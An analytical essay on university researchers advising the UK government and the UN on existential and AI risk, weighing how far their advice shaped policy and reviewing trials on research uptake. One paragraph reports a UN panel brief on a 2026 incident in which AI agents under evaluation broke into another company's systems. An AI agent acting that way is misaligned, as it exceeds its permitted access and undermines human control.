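# Academics as advisers to governments and the UN on existential and AI risk

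## Who the academic advisers are and how they reach governments and the UN

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential. The dangers most often cited are engineered pandemics, nuclear war and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Since the mid-2000s, a small number of university researchers have studied such dangers and tried to bring their findings to policymakers. Those who advise a government or international body while holding a university job are academic advisers.

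Two British groups did much of the early work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005, and it grew to about 40 staff before closing in April 2024. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) started at Cambridge in 2012. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a history by one of FHI's longest-serving researchers, calls them sibling institutes. FHI was pushed towards policy from the start because the Oxford school that first funded it wanted researchers to explain how their work could change anything.

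Governments have reasons of their own to listen. Officials who plan for floods can study past floods, but nobody has a record of human extinctions to consult, and estimates of very unlikely catastrophes are easy to misread. Anders Sandberg worked on this problem with Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, and Rafaela Hillerbrand. Suppose a safety analysis puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. The analysis may contain a mistake, so the full probability has two parts:

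P(disaster) = P(disaster | analysis sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | analysis flawed) × P(flawed)

If one in a thousand such analyses is flawed, the risk from a flawed analysis outweighs the calculated risk unless the chance of disaster given a flaw is below one in a million. An official can then learn very little from the headline figure. Sandberg recounts that the three applied this reasoning to fears that particle accelerators might destroy the planet and found earlier risk assessments somewhat flawed.

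The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a UN body, described an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers need evidence about AI before they act, but by the time it exists it may be too late. The panel added that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models because that expertise is concentrated where companies build them.

University researchers also approach governments themselves. In *Pathways to Linking Science and Policy in the Field of Global Risk*, Rios Rojas, Richards and Rhodes remind their colleagues at CSER that the UK's national assessment of university research gives credit for effects on public policy. Their guide describes six cases of CSER's policy work. Only two began with a clear opening from government, one an open call for evidence and the other a possible invitation. In the other four, the researchers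 saw a gap or used their contacts.

### The channels of advice

The channels differ mainly in formality, which strongly affects whether an outsider can later check what an adviser contributed.

A private briefing leaves the smallest record. An official invites a researcher, or the researcher proposes a meeting. Rios Rojas and colleagues recommend that advisers briefing the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of the UK government, settle the agenda beforehand, follow a script and avoid improvising. The adviser gives spoken recommendations, perhaps with a short paper, and nobody has to respond to them. Rios Rojas and colleagues also suggest asking afterwards for the "action notes", a list of points the government has taken from the meeting. The participants receive these notes, but the public generally does not.

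Evidence to a parliament is easier to trace. A committee publishes a call for evidence, anyone may respond in writing, and the committee invites some people to speak. When the House of Lords called for evidence on AI, CSER researchers drafted a joint paper, set out the evidence in bullet points and divided the follow-up questions by expertise. By convention, the UK government replies in writing to a select committee's report, normally within two months. It doesn't have to reply to individual witnesses, so an adviser's point gets an official answer only if the committee adopts it. Sandberg names eight FHI researchers whom the UK parliament invited to present, including Ord and Bostrom, but gives no dates or committees.

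The UN has no exact equivalent, though academics do send papers to its negotiators, who can use or ignore them. In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) proposed a design for the panel while governments were still negotiating it, and revised the paper to fit the draft text of 19 March 2025.

Some of CSER's work with parliament goes beyond advice. Two of the six cases in the guide concern drafting a bill and founding an All-Party Parliamentary Group, an informal club of members from different parties. Rios Rojas and colleagues list campaigning, fundraising and lobbying among the skills these require. It is useful for officials to know that the experts they hear from at such a centre also want a particular outcome, though this is no reason to dismiss them.

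The editor of an official report may commission a chapter from a researcher. Ord has written two such chapters. The first, with Nick Beckstead, covered existential risk from emerging technologies for the 2014 annual report of the UK government's chief scientific adviser. The second covered existential risks to humanity for the UN's 2020 Human Development Report. Each is about six pages long. Nobody has to respond to a commissioned chapter, and it doesn't commit the government to anything because it carries the author's name. But the chapter is dated and published in an official report, so anyone can compare it with later policy.

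On a secondment, a researcher works temporarily in a government department. The department decides what it needs, and the researcher writes for colleagues and managers, who respond as they would to any member of staff. The public sees little of this work. According to Sandberg, several junior FHI researchers took secondments to advise on technology policy, but he doesn't name them or the departments.

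### Expert panels

An expert panel is a group of specialists appointed to report on a subject under a formal mandate. Two international panels on AI now matter most, and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, has a leading role in both.

The International AI Safety Report grew out of the UK's November 2023 summit on AI safety. Bengio chairs it, and roughly a hundred researchers, many of them at universities, contribute to its review of the science on the risks of general-purpose AI. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, provides the secretariat. Thirty countries, the European Union, the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) and the UN each nominate one person to a separate panel, whose members advise Bengio on the content and promote the findings at home. The UK government's July 2025 notice on the *International AI Safety Report* lists 31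 panel members, only four of them as professors or academics. Most of the others are officials or work for public agencies.

Bengio's team published an interim report in May 2024, a first full edition in January 2025, two shorter updates later that year and a second full edition in February 2026. No government has to reply to any of them. Other experts use them. The UN panel, for example, cited the first update in its own report.

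That UN panel has a firmer legal basis. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Secretary-General runs an open call and recommends 40 people, whom the Assembly appoints for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and candidates must disclose conflicts of interest. The panel must produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year on existing research into the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military domain, and may add thematic briefs when it sees a need. Minkara (2026) explains that the idea for the panel came from an earlier group of advisers to the Secretary-General.

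The choice of members caused a dispute. More than 2,600 people applied, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN's digital office and UNESCO reviewed the applications, according to Secretary-General António Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). The American delegate objected to "the nontransparent way" of choosing the members, the Inquirer reported. The complaint has some basis in the rules. Although the call and its criteria were public, the Secretary-General made the final selection and had to give "due consideration" to governments' nominations.

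Judging by the biographies in the United Nations' *Panel Members*, about 26 of the panel's 40 members work mainly for a university, and four more hold a university post alongside another job. Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta, Salesforce and the Russian bank Sberbank each have an employee on the panel. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate.

Panel members have considerable freedom in what they write because, according to the United Nations, their findings need no UN review or approval. By contrast, governments approve the main summaries of the UN's climate panel line by line. The AI panel presents its annual report to a yearly meeting of governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and its chairs brief the General Assembly up to twice a year, but governments need not act on what they hear. Governments also keep some influence over the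 panel, because the General Assembly may reconsider its terms at a review in 2027 and the panel relies on voluntary funding, so far from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such bodies lose authority when they fail to balance scientific credibility with political legitimacy.

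The panel first met in March 2026 and released a preliminary report on 1 July, after a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The report covers topics from farming and schooling to catastrophic risk. In its discussion of catastrophic risk, the panel wrote that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems are lacking. When it announced the report, the panel promised a first comprehensive report for 2027 (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026).

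Two thematic briefs followed. The panel announced the first on 21 September in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). That brief dealt with an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel concluded that stopping the agents this time did not guarantee that humans can reliably control such systems. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also did not treat the uncertainty as a sign of safety. The other brief, listed in November as UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, covers what countries need to benefit from AI and has little to do with existential risk.

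### The records of Ord, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Sandberg

None of the three researchers most often used as examples of this kind of advising sits on the UN panel or on the advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report. They have mostly advised through less formal channels, where credit is hard to establish. This is partly because biographies mix claims that readers can look up, such as a chapter or a seat on a named group, with vaguer ones such as "has advised", which could cover a year of drafting or a single phone call. Rios Rojas and colleagues acknowledge that the disadvantages of policy work include advice that nobody uses, impact that is difficult to track, and job applications that ask about publications but not about policy.

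Ord has the most published advisory work that a reader can check. Sandberg gives five examples of FHI reports written to help governments manage large risks, and Ord is an author of all five. They are the two commissioned chapters, a 2014 paper on unprecedented technological risks, a 2021 proposal for reorganising how the UK government manages risk, and *Future Proof*, a 2021 report on the country's resilience that he wrote with ten others. Sandberg also says that Ord advised the UN Secretary-General's office on existential risk and future generations. *Dr Toby Ord*, a biography from his current employer, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, says more broadly that he "has advised" the UN, the World Health Organization, the OECD and the UK Prime Minister's Office, but it names no document or date for any of them.

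Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whose doctorate is in genome evolution, has mainly built and run institutions. He managed research programmes at FHI from 2011, became CSER's founding executive director, and served as its acting director from 2021 to 2023. He now directs a Cambridge programme on the risks and governance of advanced AI. His clearest advisory role is as a member of the OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures, which is listed on his OECD profile page, *Sean Ó hÉigeartaigh*. He also co-wrote the 2014 paper on technological risks with Ord and others, and co-chairs the governance programme of the World AI Conference in China. Sandberg's five examples come from FHI, so they would not include most of what Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote at Cambridge.

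The largest and vaguest claim about him is that he has advised the OECD, the UN and others, and the UK government "up to Ministerial level". The same sentence appears word for word in CSaP's *Dr Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh*, a page from Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, and SCAI's *Seán Ó HÉIGEARTAIGH* (2025), from a Singapore government conference site, so the second page adds no independent support. The Singapore page lists him as CSER's director, while the Cambridge page lists him as its former executive director. The claim about his advisory work may well be true, but it gives a reader nothing to check.

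Sandberg's own record consists mostly of papers, talks and public explanation. Several of the papers bear on policy, including one with Cassidy Nelson on which kinds of people pose the greatest biological risk as technology spreads, and others with other colleagues on layers of defence against extinction and on the governance of global catastrophes. He also joined the board of ALLFED, a non-profit that works on feeding people after the largest disasters. But in his history of FHI, he does not list himself among the eight researchers he names as having presented to the UK parliament, and he is not an author of any of the five policy reports he gives as examples. He could have included his own appearances, so the omission is some evidence that he made few or none, though he warns that the account is neither unbiased nor complete.

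## What official documents show about the advisers' influence

Checking an adviser's published work against later policy involves finding the advice, finding the later official text, comparing their proposals and dates, and considering what else could explain any match. This usually establishes uptake, which means that an adviser's idea appeared in an official text, decision, budget or institution. Attribution, or how far a policy is due to that adviser, is much harder to judge.

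Politicians can take up advice in ways that commit a government to very little. A minister who repeats an adviser's phrase has promised nothing, and a parliamentary committee can recommend a new body but can't create it. Advice has a firmer effect when a government acts on it by passing a law, setting up an institution or spending money.

A match is evidence of influence only to the extent that it would have been unlikely without the advice. In terms of odds:

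odds that the advice mattered, given a match = prior odds × P(match | advice mattered) / P(match | advice did not matter)

After Covid-19, many people in Westminster wanted someone in charge of national risk, so a match between the advice and later policy on that general idea was likely even without the advisers' influence. Such a match is therefore very weak evidence of influence. An unusual detail that appears first in the advice and later in the policy is much stronger evidence. Comparing documents also misses some influence. If an adviser privately persuades an official to drop a bad plan, there is no later text to compare.

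### Future generations at the UN

In September 2020, governments marking the UN's 75th anniversary asked for a report on how the organisation should respond to "current and future challenges". Ord's chapter on existential risk came out that December in the Human Development Report. Guterres's staff consulted Ord as an outside expert while preparing the report governments had requested.

According to his supporters at the time, Ord stressed that "future generations" should not simply mean today's young people, and that international institutions should prepare for disasters worse than Covid-19, including existential ones. In *Our Common Agenda*, published in September 2021, Guterres distinguished young people from future generations and warned of "more extreme, or even existential, threats". The distinction is better evidence of Ord's influence than the warning, because the pandemic would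 have prompted talk of catastrophe anyway, whereas a drafter could easily have left the distinction out. But Guterres also called the power to spread large-scale disinformation an existential risk to humanity, a much broader use of the term than Ord's, so his staff seem to have adopted the term more readily than Ord's definition of it.

Guterres could only make proposals, most of which needed governments' support. Some had already met resistance by the end of 2022, as Lynch (2022) reported in *DevExplains*, an article for the development news site Devex.

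| Proposal in *Our Common Agenda* | What happened |
|---|---|
| A Declaration on Future Generations | Governments adopted one in September 2024. It isn't legally binding, and they plan to review it in the session that opens in 2028. |
| A Special Envoy for Future Generations | Governments noted the idea in the declaration without committing to it. |
| A new role for the Trusteeship Council, a dormant UN organ, on behalf of future generations | The United States and other key Security Council members had effectively killed it by the end of 2022, according to Lynch. |
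| A Futures Lab to study long-term effects of policy | The UN set one up. An official told Lynch that it plans five to ten years ahead. |
| A global risk report every five years | The UN published a Global Risk Report in 2025. |
| An Emergency Platform for global crises | In 2024 governments agreed to strengthen the UN's response to "complex global shocks", a looser commitment. |
| A Global Digital Compact, covering AI among other things | Governments adopted it in 2024 and used it to commit themselves to the UN's scientific panel on AI. |

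The plans for institutions shrank at each stage. In a March 2023 policy brief, *To Think and Act for Future Generations*, Guterres again asked for an envoy and a declaration, and proposed a permanent forum where governments would discuss future generations. In the 2024 declaration, governments agreed to a single high-level meeting instead. But they kept the language of existential risk. Four years after Ord's chapter on the subject, they wrote of "rising catastrophic and existential risks" in the Pact for the Future, the negotiated agreement to which they attached the declaration.

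UN officials, by contrast, told Lynch that the organisation's interest in future generations went back to its Charter, whose preamble includes the aim of saving "succeeding generations from the scourge of war", and that hundreds of General Assembly resolutions had repeated the idea. They also pointed to governments with their own institutions for future generations, such as Finland, whose parliament has had a Committee for the Future since 1993.

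The history largely supports them, since Ord can't have originated any of these ideas. In a 1997 declaration on responsibilities towards future generations, the members of UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, warned that humankind's very existence was under threat. A 2013 UN report raised the idea of a high commissioner for future generations. The plan for the Trusteeship Council goes back to 1995, when an international commission proposed that the Council should look after the global commons.

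However, the officials had a reason to play down the connection. Lynch was writing in December 2022, weeks after the collapse of the cryptocurrency businesses of Sam Bankman-Fried, a prominent backer of effective altruism. Ord is closely associated with that philanthropic movement, and officials were keen to keep their distance. Ord's supporters, for their part, had strong reasons to see his influence in the report.

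Volker Türk, then an adviser to Guterres, led the drafting team. Even people close to the drafting disagreed about its sources. One insider told Lynch that some contributors took inspiration from *The Ministry for the Future*, a novel by Kim Stanley Robinson about a UN agency that defends future people. Another official denied that the novel influenced the main authors.

On this evidence, Ord probably affected the wording of *Our Common Agenda*, and perhaps the prominence it gave to the worst risks. There is little reason to think that the declaration's existence depended on him. It is also unclear how much the new language has changed diplomats' work. Richard Gowan, a UN specialist at the International Crisis Group, told Lynch that the drafters sincerely believed in the long-term perspective, but he doubted that most officials or diplomats were changing how they thought.

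### A chief risk officer for the UK

The British case offers a closer comparison, because Ord sent a costed plan to a parliamentary committee that later recommended something similar. The House of Lords appointed its Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning in October 2020 and called for evidence that December. Ord's written submission, *Three lines of defence*, adapted a standard arrangement from industry in which the people who run an activity manage its risks, a central office holds them to account, and an independent body audits the whole system.

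In Ord's version, eight small units in government departments would each handle one type of extreme risk, such as AI, biological threats or failure of the electrical grid. A new Deputy National Security Adviser, with an office of 11 including the adviser, would oversee them. A 13-person National Extreme Risks Institute outside government would do the auditing. Ord put the cost at £8.26 million a year, half of it a fund for the first improvements. He added that philanthropists might pay part of this and that about 20 experts were interested in working in the new bodies. The possible funding and staff made the plan easier to carry out, but Ord was also recommending institutions that members of his own field hoped to staff. FHI published the plan as a working paper, *Proposal for a New 'Three Lines of Defence' Approach* (Ord, 2021).

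That June, *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and colleagues, 2021) repeated the plan and renamed the senior post Chief Risk Officer. The report was for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank. Within days, the news site Axios covered the idea in *The world needs a chief risk officer* (Axios, 2021).

The House of Lords committee's *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (December 2021) called for an Office for Preparedness and Resilience under a Government Chief Risk Officer. The report also matches Ord and colleagues on some details. They had already complained that the National Risk Register's estimate for a new infectious disease was at most 100 deaths, and the committee made the same complaint. Both also wanted assessors to rate how vulnerable the country is to a risk, as well as how likely the risk is.

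Yet the two groups wanted their chief risk officers for different purposes. Ord and colleagues said the main problem was unclear accountability. They put the officer inside government, with power to assign risks to ministers, and left auditing to the separate institute. The committee wanted its officer to run an outside body that would set standards and carry out the audits itself. The committee's chair, Lord Arbuthnot, later told the House that the government needed independent challenge to avoid "complacency and groupthink", according to the transcript from Parallel Parliament (2023).

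After the committee had reported, Ord, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Angus Mercer, the think tank's chief executive, returned to the plan in CSER's *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*. They called a clear distinction between the central office and the independent reviewer "fundamental". If the committee did borrow from Ord, it dropped a feature he considered essential. However, Ord's written evidence had said that the central team would ideally be a non-departmental public body, and the committee chose much the same form, which is some evidence that it borrowed from him.

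The committee heard 85 witnesses and received 99 written submissions. In the passage leading up to the recommendation, it quoted Tim Stone of the Nuclear Industry Association, the statistician David Spiegelhalter, the former minister Oliver Letwin and the engineer Brian Collins, all of whom wanted an independent body of some kind. That passage does not mention Ord. Letwin argued that a minister for resilience would never have the rank to make the Treasury spend money on something that wasn't happening yet, and the committee adopted his argument.

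Some of those witnesses had ties to Ord's circle. Letwin had endorsed *Future Proof*, although he had also written a book on national catastrophe. Two contributors to *Future Proof*, Cassidy Nelson and Piers Millett of FHI, gave oral evidence, and the committee quoted Nelson on the first page of its introduction. Simon Beard of CSER also appeared. The idea may therefore have reached the committee through several people who already agreed with one another, and documents alone can't show who persuaded whom.

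Lord Rees, the astronomer who co-founded CSER, was one of the committee's 12 members. Two others, Lord Browne and Lord Triesman, declared that they were visiting researchers at CSER. Rees and Browne had both endorsed *Future Proof*. In a January 2023 debate, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)* (2023), the Cabinet Office minister Baroness Neville-Rolfe described the committee's report as "fathered—or perhaps grandfathered" by Rees. This is the most direct official statement of credit in the British case, though it was a courtesy extended to a member of the committee.

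### The government's response

Ministers welcomed the report but put off its main proposal. In the Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022), published that March, they promised only "further consideration" of the new office and the chief risk officer, after a review of crisis capabilities and the public inquiry into Covid-19. They worried that a new post might weaken the accountability of those already managing each risk. They also wrote that the government had separately identified many of the committee's proposed improvements through its own reviews and other reports. The government had an interest in saying so, but several of those reviews were public and some were already under way.

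A week later, the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee also asked for an independent chief risk officer. *MPs renew call for government to create chief risk officer role* (Markson, 2022) reports that two of the most senior civil servants had resisted the idea in January. Alex Chisholm of the Cabinet Office said the post could blur accountability and encourage buck-passing, and Chris Wormald of the health department doubted that one person could do the job. The government preferred to appoint a head of the risk management profession, which Nigel Boardman had recommended in a review of pandemic procurement. That post was meant to raise standards among risk managers and had much less authority than Ord or the Lords wanted.

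The government did not appoint a Government Chief Risk Officer, but the Cabinet Office reorganised its emergency staff. By February 2024 it had a Resilience Director and a separate director for COBR, the government's crisis centre. Both appear on the witness list in the Public Accounts Committee's *Government resilience* (2024). In July 2024 the Covid-19 inquiry recommended an independent statutory body to advise on preparedness, which it probably would not have done if the office proposed by the Lords had existed.

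Smaller recommendations had more effect. The Lords had asked the government to publish more of its confidential risk assessment, and in August 2023 the government issued a National Risk Register covering 89 risks. According to an official's article published by EPC Resilience, it was the first register to follow the structure and content of the classified version. The Lords' request was one influence on this change, but the government had also commissioned a review from the Royal Academy of Engineering and consulted several hundred people about its methods.

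The closest match between *Future Proof* itself and government policy is on biosecurity. In June 2021, Ord and colleagues recommended a "Biosecurity Leadership Council" to bring security officials and bioscientists together. Two years later, the government promised a UK Biosecurity Leadership Council in its Biological Security Strategy. The match in both name and purpose is hard to dismiss as coincidence, but officials may have copied Britain's existing, similarly named council for synthetic biology. FHI's biosecurity researchers wrote this part of *Future Proof*, so any credit belongs mainly to them.

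*Future Proof* also called for the government to track progress in AI and recruit more technical experts, and AISI now does both. But ministers founded AISI in 2023, after ChatGPT had made AI a political priority around the world, so AISI's work is weak evidence that the report had any effect.

Ord, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Mercer quoted Penny Mordaunt, then the minister responsible for resilience, who had said in July 2021 that the government needed to follow the work of organisations like the "Oxford Institute on the Future of Humanity". She plainly meant the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), and her remark shows that its research had reached a minister. Few documents of this kind show that. The three also wrote that officials were already exploring the three-lines model across Whitehall. They cited no document for this, and since the model is common in industry, officials could have come across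 it without Ord.

### Oxford's claim about a Commission on AI

Universities must argue for their own influence when they enter the UK's national research assessment. For the 2021 round, the University of Oxford submitted *AI*, an impact case study on FHI's work. According to its summary, Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and FHI's other research had led to new policy on AI. A good result brings a university money and prestige, so Oxford probably presented the strongest evidence available.

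The leading example is the testimony that Owen Cotton-Barratt, an FHI researcher, gave to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee in March 2016. Oxford says this testimony "informed" the committee's recommendation for a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which would set out principles for the technology and advise on regulation. The committee did make that recommendation, but "informed" is a weak claim, since every witness informs a committee's report to some degree. Oxford cited the report itself as evidence and supplied no statement from a member or clerk about what had persuaded the committee.

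The government never set up the Commission. The nearest equivalent was the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an advisory body that ministers announced in the November 2017 budget and placed inside a government department. It had other likely origins in that year's Conservative Party manifesto, which promised a commission on data use and ethics, and in a call by the Royal Society and the British Academy for a new body to oversee data governance. Cotton-Barratt's testimony may have added a little to the demand for such a body, but nothing in Oxford's case connects the testimony with the Centre.

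Oxford's other examples from British politics are also only recommendations. After Bostrom testified in October 2017, a Lords committee on AI called for more PhD places in the subject. University computer scientists would surely have wanted those anyway. The committee also said grant applicants should have to show awareness of how others might misuse their research. This is better evidence of FHI's influence because it is closer to FHI's particular concerns. An All-Party Parliamentary Group quoted Allan Dafoe, who led FHI's work on AI governance, before recommending that Britain give more attention to AI policy abroad. Such groups have no official power. Oxford listed all of this under a heading about changed policy but did not identify any law, budget or government decision that followed.

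The most convincing testimony in the case study comes from Open Philanthropy, a private American grant-maker that had committed about $115 million since 2015 to projects on the risks of advanced AI. Its chief executive publicly named *Superintelligence* among the reasons he took the subject seriously, and a programme officer told Oxford that Bostrom's work had directly informed the organisation's decisions. Open Philanthropy was also a major funder of FHI, so it wasn't neutral. Still, the people who controlled the money explained what had changed their minds, and Oxford offered no comparable statement from a British minister or official.

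## What surveys and experiments show about researchers' influence on policy

Single cases don't show what a government would have done without the advice. Randomised trials address this by choosing at random which politicians hear from researchers and comparing them with the rest. Several teams have run such trials, mostly on subjects far from existential risk, such as tax collection and child welfare.

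### Attention and the wording of bills

Attention is the easiest outcome to measure. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) reports an experiment in which the researchers and a think tank emailed all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States in late 2021. Some legislators received expert information about AI, others received a story, such as one about a man mistakenly arrested because of facial recognition software, and a control group received only background on the think tank. Stories raised engagement by 30% compared with the control emails, and expert information did about as well.

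Engagement here meant clicking on a link, or signing up for or attending a webinar. Schiff and Schiff report no margin of error in this account, and a 30% rise on a low click rate could mean only a few more people. The two kinds of email did equally well, which suggests that academic advisers' specialist knowledge gets no more attention than a good anecdote.

In *Lawmakers Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, Crowley, Scott and colleagues looked at what politicians write. They randomly assigned 96 congressional offices and 226 researchers to a programme that connected them or to a control group. Programme staff asked each office what evidence it needed on child and family policy, then trained researchers with the right expertise and arranged meetings. Offices could then ask for a briefing, testimony or comments on a draft bill. Control offices received publicly available research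 material.

In the six months from April 2019, the offices introduced 405 bills on children and families, of which 108 contained language about research. Crowley and colleagues report that "23.30% more" of the programme's offices than of the control offices introduced such a bill. They don't make clear whether this is a gap in percentage points or a relative increase, and the main text gives no confidence interval. If the groups in this small trial were about equal in size, a gap of 23 points would be hard to explain by chance, but a relative increase of 23%, or roughly 14 points, could plausibly be luck.

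The measure is also broad. A bill counted if it referred to scientific evidence, reported statistics or merely called for more studies, so it could count even if the researchers had not changed what it would do. Crowley and Scott (2023), in *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together*, note that federal bills on behavioural health were over three times more likely to become law if they cited scientific evidence. This is a correlation, and capable offices may be better both at finding research and at getting bills passed.

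Crowley and colleagues also surveyed the offices' staff. Those in the programme valued research as a way to understand issues 7% more than the control group did (p = 0.04), but they did not value it more as a way to shape policy directly or to argue for or against existing proposals. One positive result out of three is modest evidence, because if the programme had no effect and the three tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below the usual 5% threshold would be 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. A later review of the programme, *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact*, calls this kind of approach "experimentally proven effective", which is too strong.

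### Beliefs and adoption

The best evidence that research can change what governments do comes from two experiments in Brazil. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues ran them with the help of a national association of municipalities and reported the results in *How Research Affects Policy* (2021).

The first concerned beliefs. The team asked 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, how much an early childhood programme would raise test scores in their own area. It then showed many of them the result of a real study and asked again. The answers fit a simple weighted average:

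new belief = (1 − w) × old belief + w × study's result

In the first round, officials moved on average a little over a third of the way towards the study's result (w was about 0.37). But 28% didn't move at all, and 15% moved away from it. Some of this may be rounding, because officials could answer only in fairly coarse steps. They gave larger studies more weight, but probably not as much more as the difference in size justified.

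The second experiment measured policy. Hjort and colleagues took 1,818 mayors who were attending a convention and invited a random 881 of them to a 45-minute session on reminder letters to taxpayers, which trials in several countries had shown to increase payment. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers telephoned the municipalities to ask whether they sent such reminders. Because many invited mayors stayed away, the team estimated the effect of attending like this:

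effect of attending = (adoption if invited − adoption if not invited) ÷ (attendance if invited − attendance if not invited)

Attending raised adoption by 10.3 percentage points, from a base of 31.7% in the control group. The standard error was 5.3 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 21. Only 37.9% of the invited mayors attended, so the invitation raised adoption by about four points. An adviser who writes to officials without knowing who will reply should expect an effect closer to four points.

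Hjort and colleagues can't rule out that a recommendation with no research behind it would have worked equally well. They chose reminder letters partly because these are cheap, simple and uncontroversial, and they warn that mayors may respond less to research on policies that are costly or politically sensitive.

Governments often stop using even cheap measures that they have tested themselves. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) followed up 73 trials in 30 US cities. In each trial, city staff and a team of behavioural scientists had tested a new version of a letter or email, such as one asking people to pay overdue fines. DellaVigna and colleagues later asked every department involved whether it still used the new version. The follow-up was not an experiment, so other differences between the cases could explain part of what they found.

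The cities had adopted the tested version in 27% of cases. The quality of the evidence made little difference, with adoption at 30% after a positive and statistically significant result and 25% after any other. Adoption depended more on whether the city had been sending a similar message before the trial. Cities that had done so adopted the new version in 67% of cases (14 of 21), compared with 12% (6 of 52) when the message was new. After adjusting for other features of the trials, the team estimated the gap at 60 percentage points, with a standard error of 15.

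DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this mainly to organisational inertia. When a letter already exists, somebody has the job of sending it and can easily change the wording. For a new letter, somebody has to take on a new task, and after most of these trials nobody did. City employees who were asked what would help them adopt successful changes ranked priority from their leaders near the top and stronger evidence near the bottom.

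### The advice schemes themselves

Few schemes for connecting researchers with policymakers have a public evaluation. In *What works to promote research-policy engagement?*, Oliver, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) identified 1,923 such activities run by 513 organisations, and found public evaluations for about 6% of the activities. Only two of the 174 formal requests for evidence had one. This category includes parliamentary calls for evidence and scientific advisory committees, and Ord sent his plan to the House of Lords through a request of this kind. The search covered the UK thoroughly but only selected organisations abroad, and it would have missed unpublished evaluations.

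Little had changed four years later. McAlary, Grama and Sigdel (2026) drew on existing documents and more than 30 interviews with officials, academics and people who work between the two for *Government and academia*, a report for the Institute for Government, a London think tank. They found more activity than in 2018, but also duplication and confusion, and wrote that evaluation "tends to be informal". Several interviewees thought secondments worked less well when a department arranged them as one-offs, because the researcher then lacked support. This is plausible, but it is the judgement of people inside the system, and the report does not compare results.

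McAlary and colleagues explain why researchers' influence is hard to measure. A researcher may change how officials understand a problem without affecting any decision the department set out to improve. A department that counts only the outcomes it planned for will miss this, but counting every possible benefit makes it hard to conclude that a scheme has failed.

In a survey by Nature (2024) of people who work in science advice, 80% of respondents called their country's system patchy or worse, 78% said science advisers lack influence in government, and 70% said advice is not a routine part of government decisions. The journal sent the survey to about 6,000 people, mostly from the mailing list of an international network for science advice. Almost 400 answered, a response rate below 7%, so the results may overrepresent people with complaints. About half of the respondents worked in research,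 and researchers have some interest in thinking that governments should listen to them more.

### Whether the results apply to existential risk

The measures in the Brazilian and American studies were cheap, and officials could see within months whether people paid their bills. Advisers on existential risk have no such feedback, so they cannot offer the large samples that made Brazilian officials more willing to change their minds. This may matter less than it seems, because the strength of the evidence had little to do with what American cities adopted.

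Inertia is probably the bigger obstacle. The most ambitious proposals on existential risk call for new offices, which need new staff, budgets and legal powers. If a city department doesn't keep sending a new letter, that suggests these proposals will be hard to carry out. The British record partly fits this pattern, since the government published more of its existing risk assessment but never appointed a chief risk officer. AISI is an exception, but ministers had already made AI a priority, which is what the American city employees said would help most.

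Many of the proposals also need several governments to act together, whereas a Brazilian mayor can send letters without another country's consent. Suppose an agreement needs five governments, and each has an independent 40% chance of accepting it. The chance that all five accept is 0.4⁵, or about 1.0%. If advisers raise one government's chance by ten percentage points, roughly the effect of the session in Brazil, the chance that all five accept rises only to about 1.3%. Real governments influence one another, so persuading a leading country could achieve much more.

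There are also reasons to expect advice on existential and AI risk to have more influence than the advice in these studies. Nearly a third of the Brazilian control group already sent reminders, because the idea was well known. When few people study a subject, fewer governments will come across an idea on their own, so advice can make more of a difference. The UN's panel noted that many governments also have no specialist of their own to ask about advanced AI.

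Researchers may also have more influence on new subjects. Schiff and Schiff found that legislators were significantly more likely to engage with the emails if their state had not yet passed a law on AI. An adviser may not have to persuade many people, either. Research discussed in Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise* found that when a legislator joins a new committee partway through a term, their usual allies start voting with them more often on the committee's subjects. If politicians follow the colleague who knows most, one well-briefed member could have considerable influence on a topic the others have never studied.

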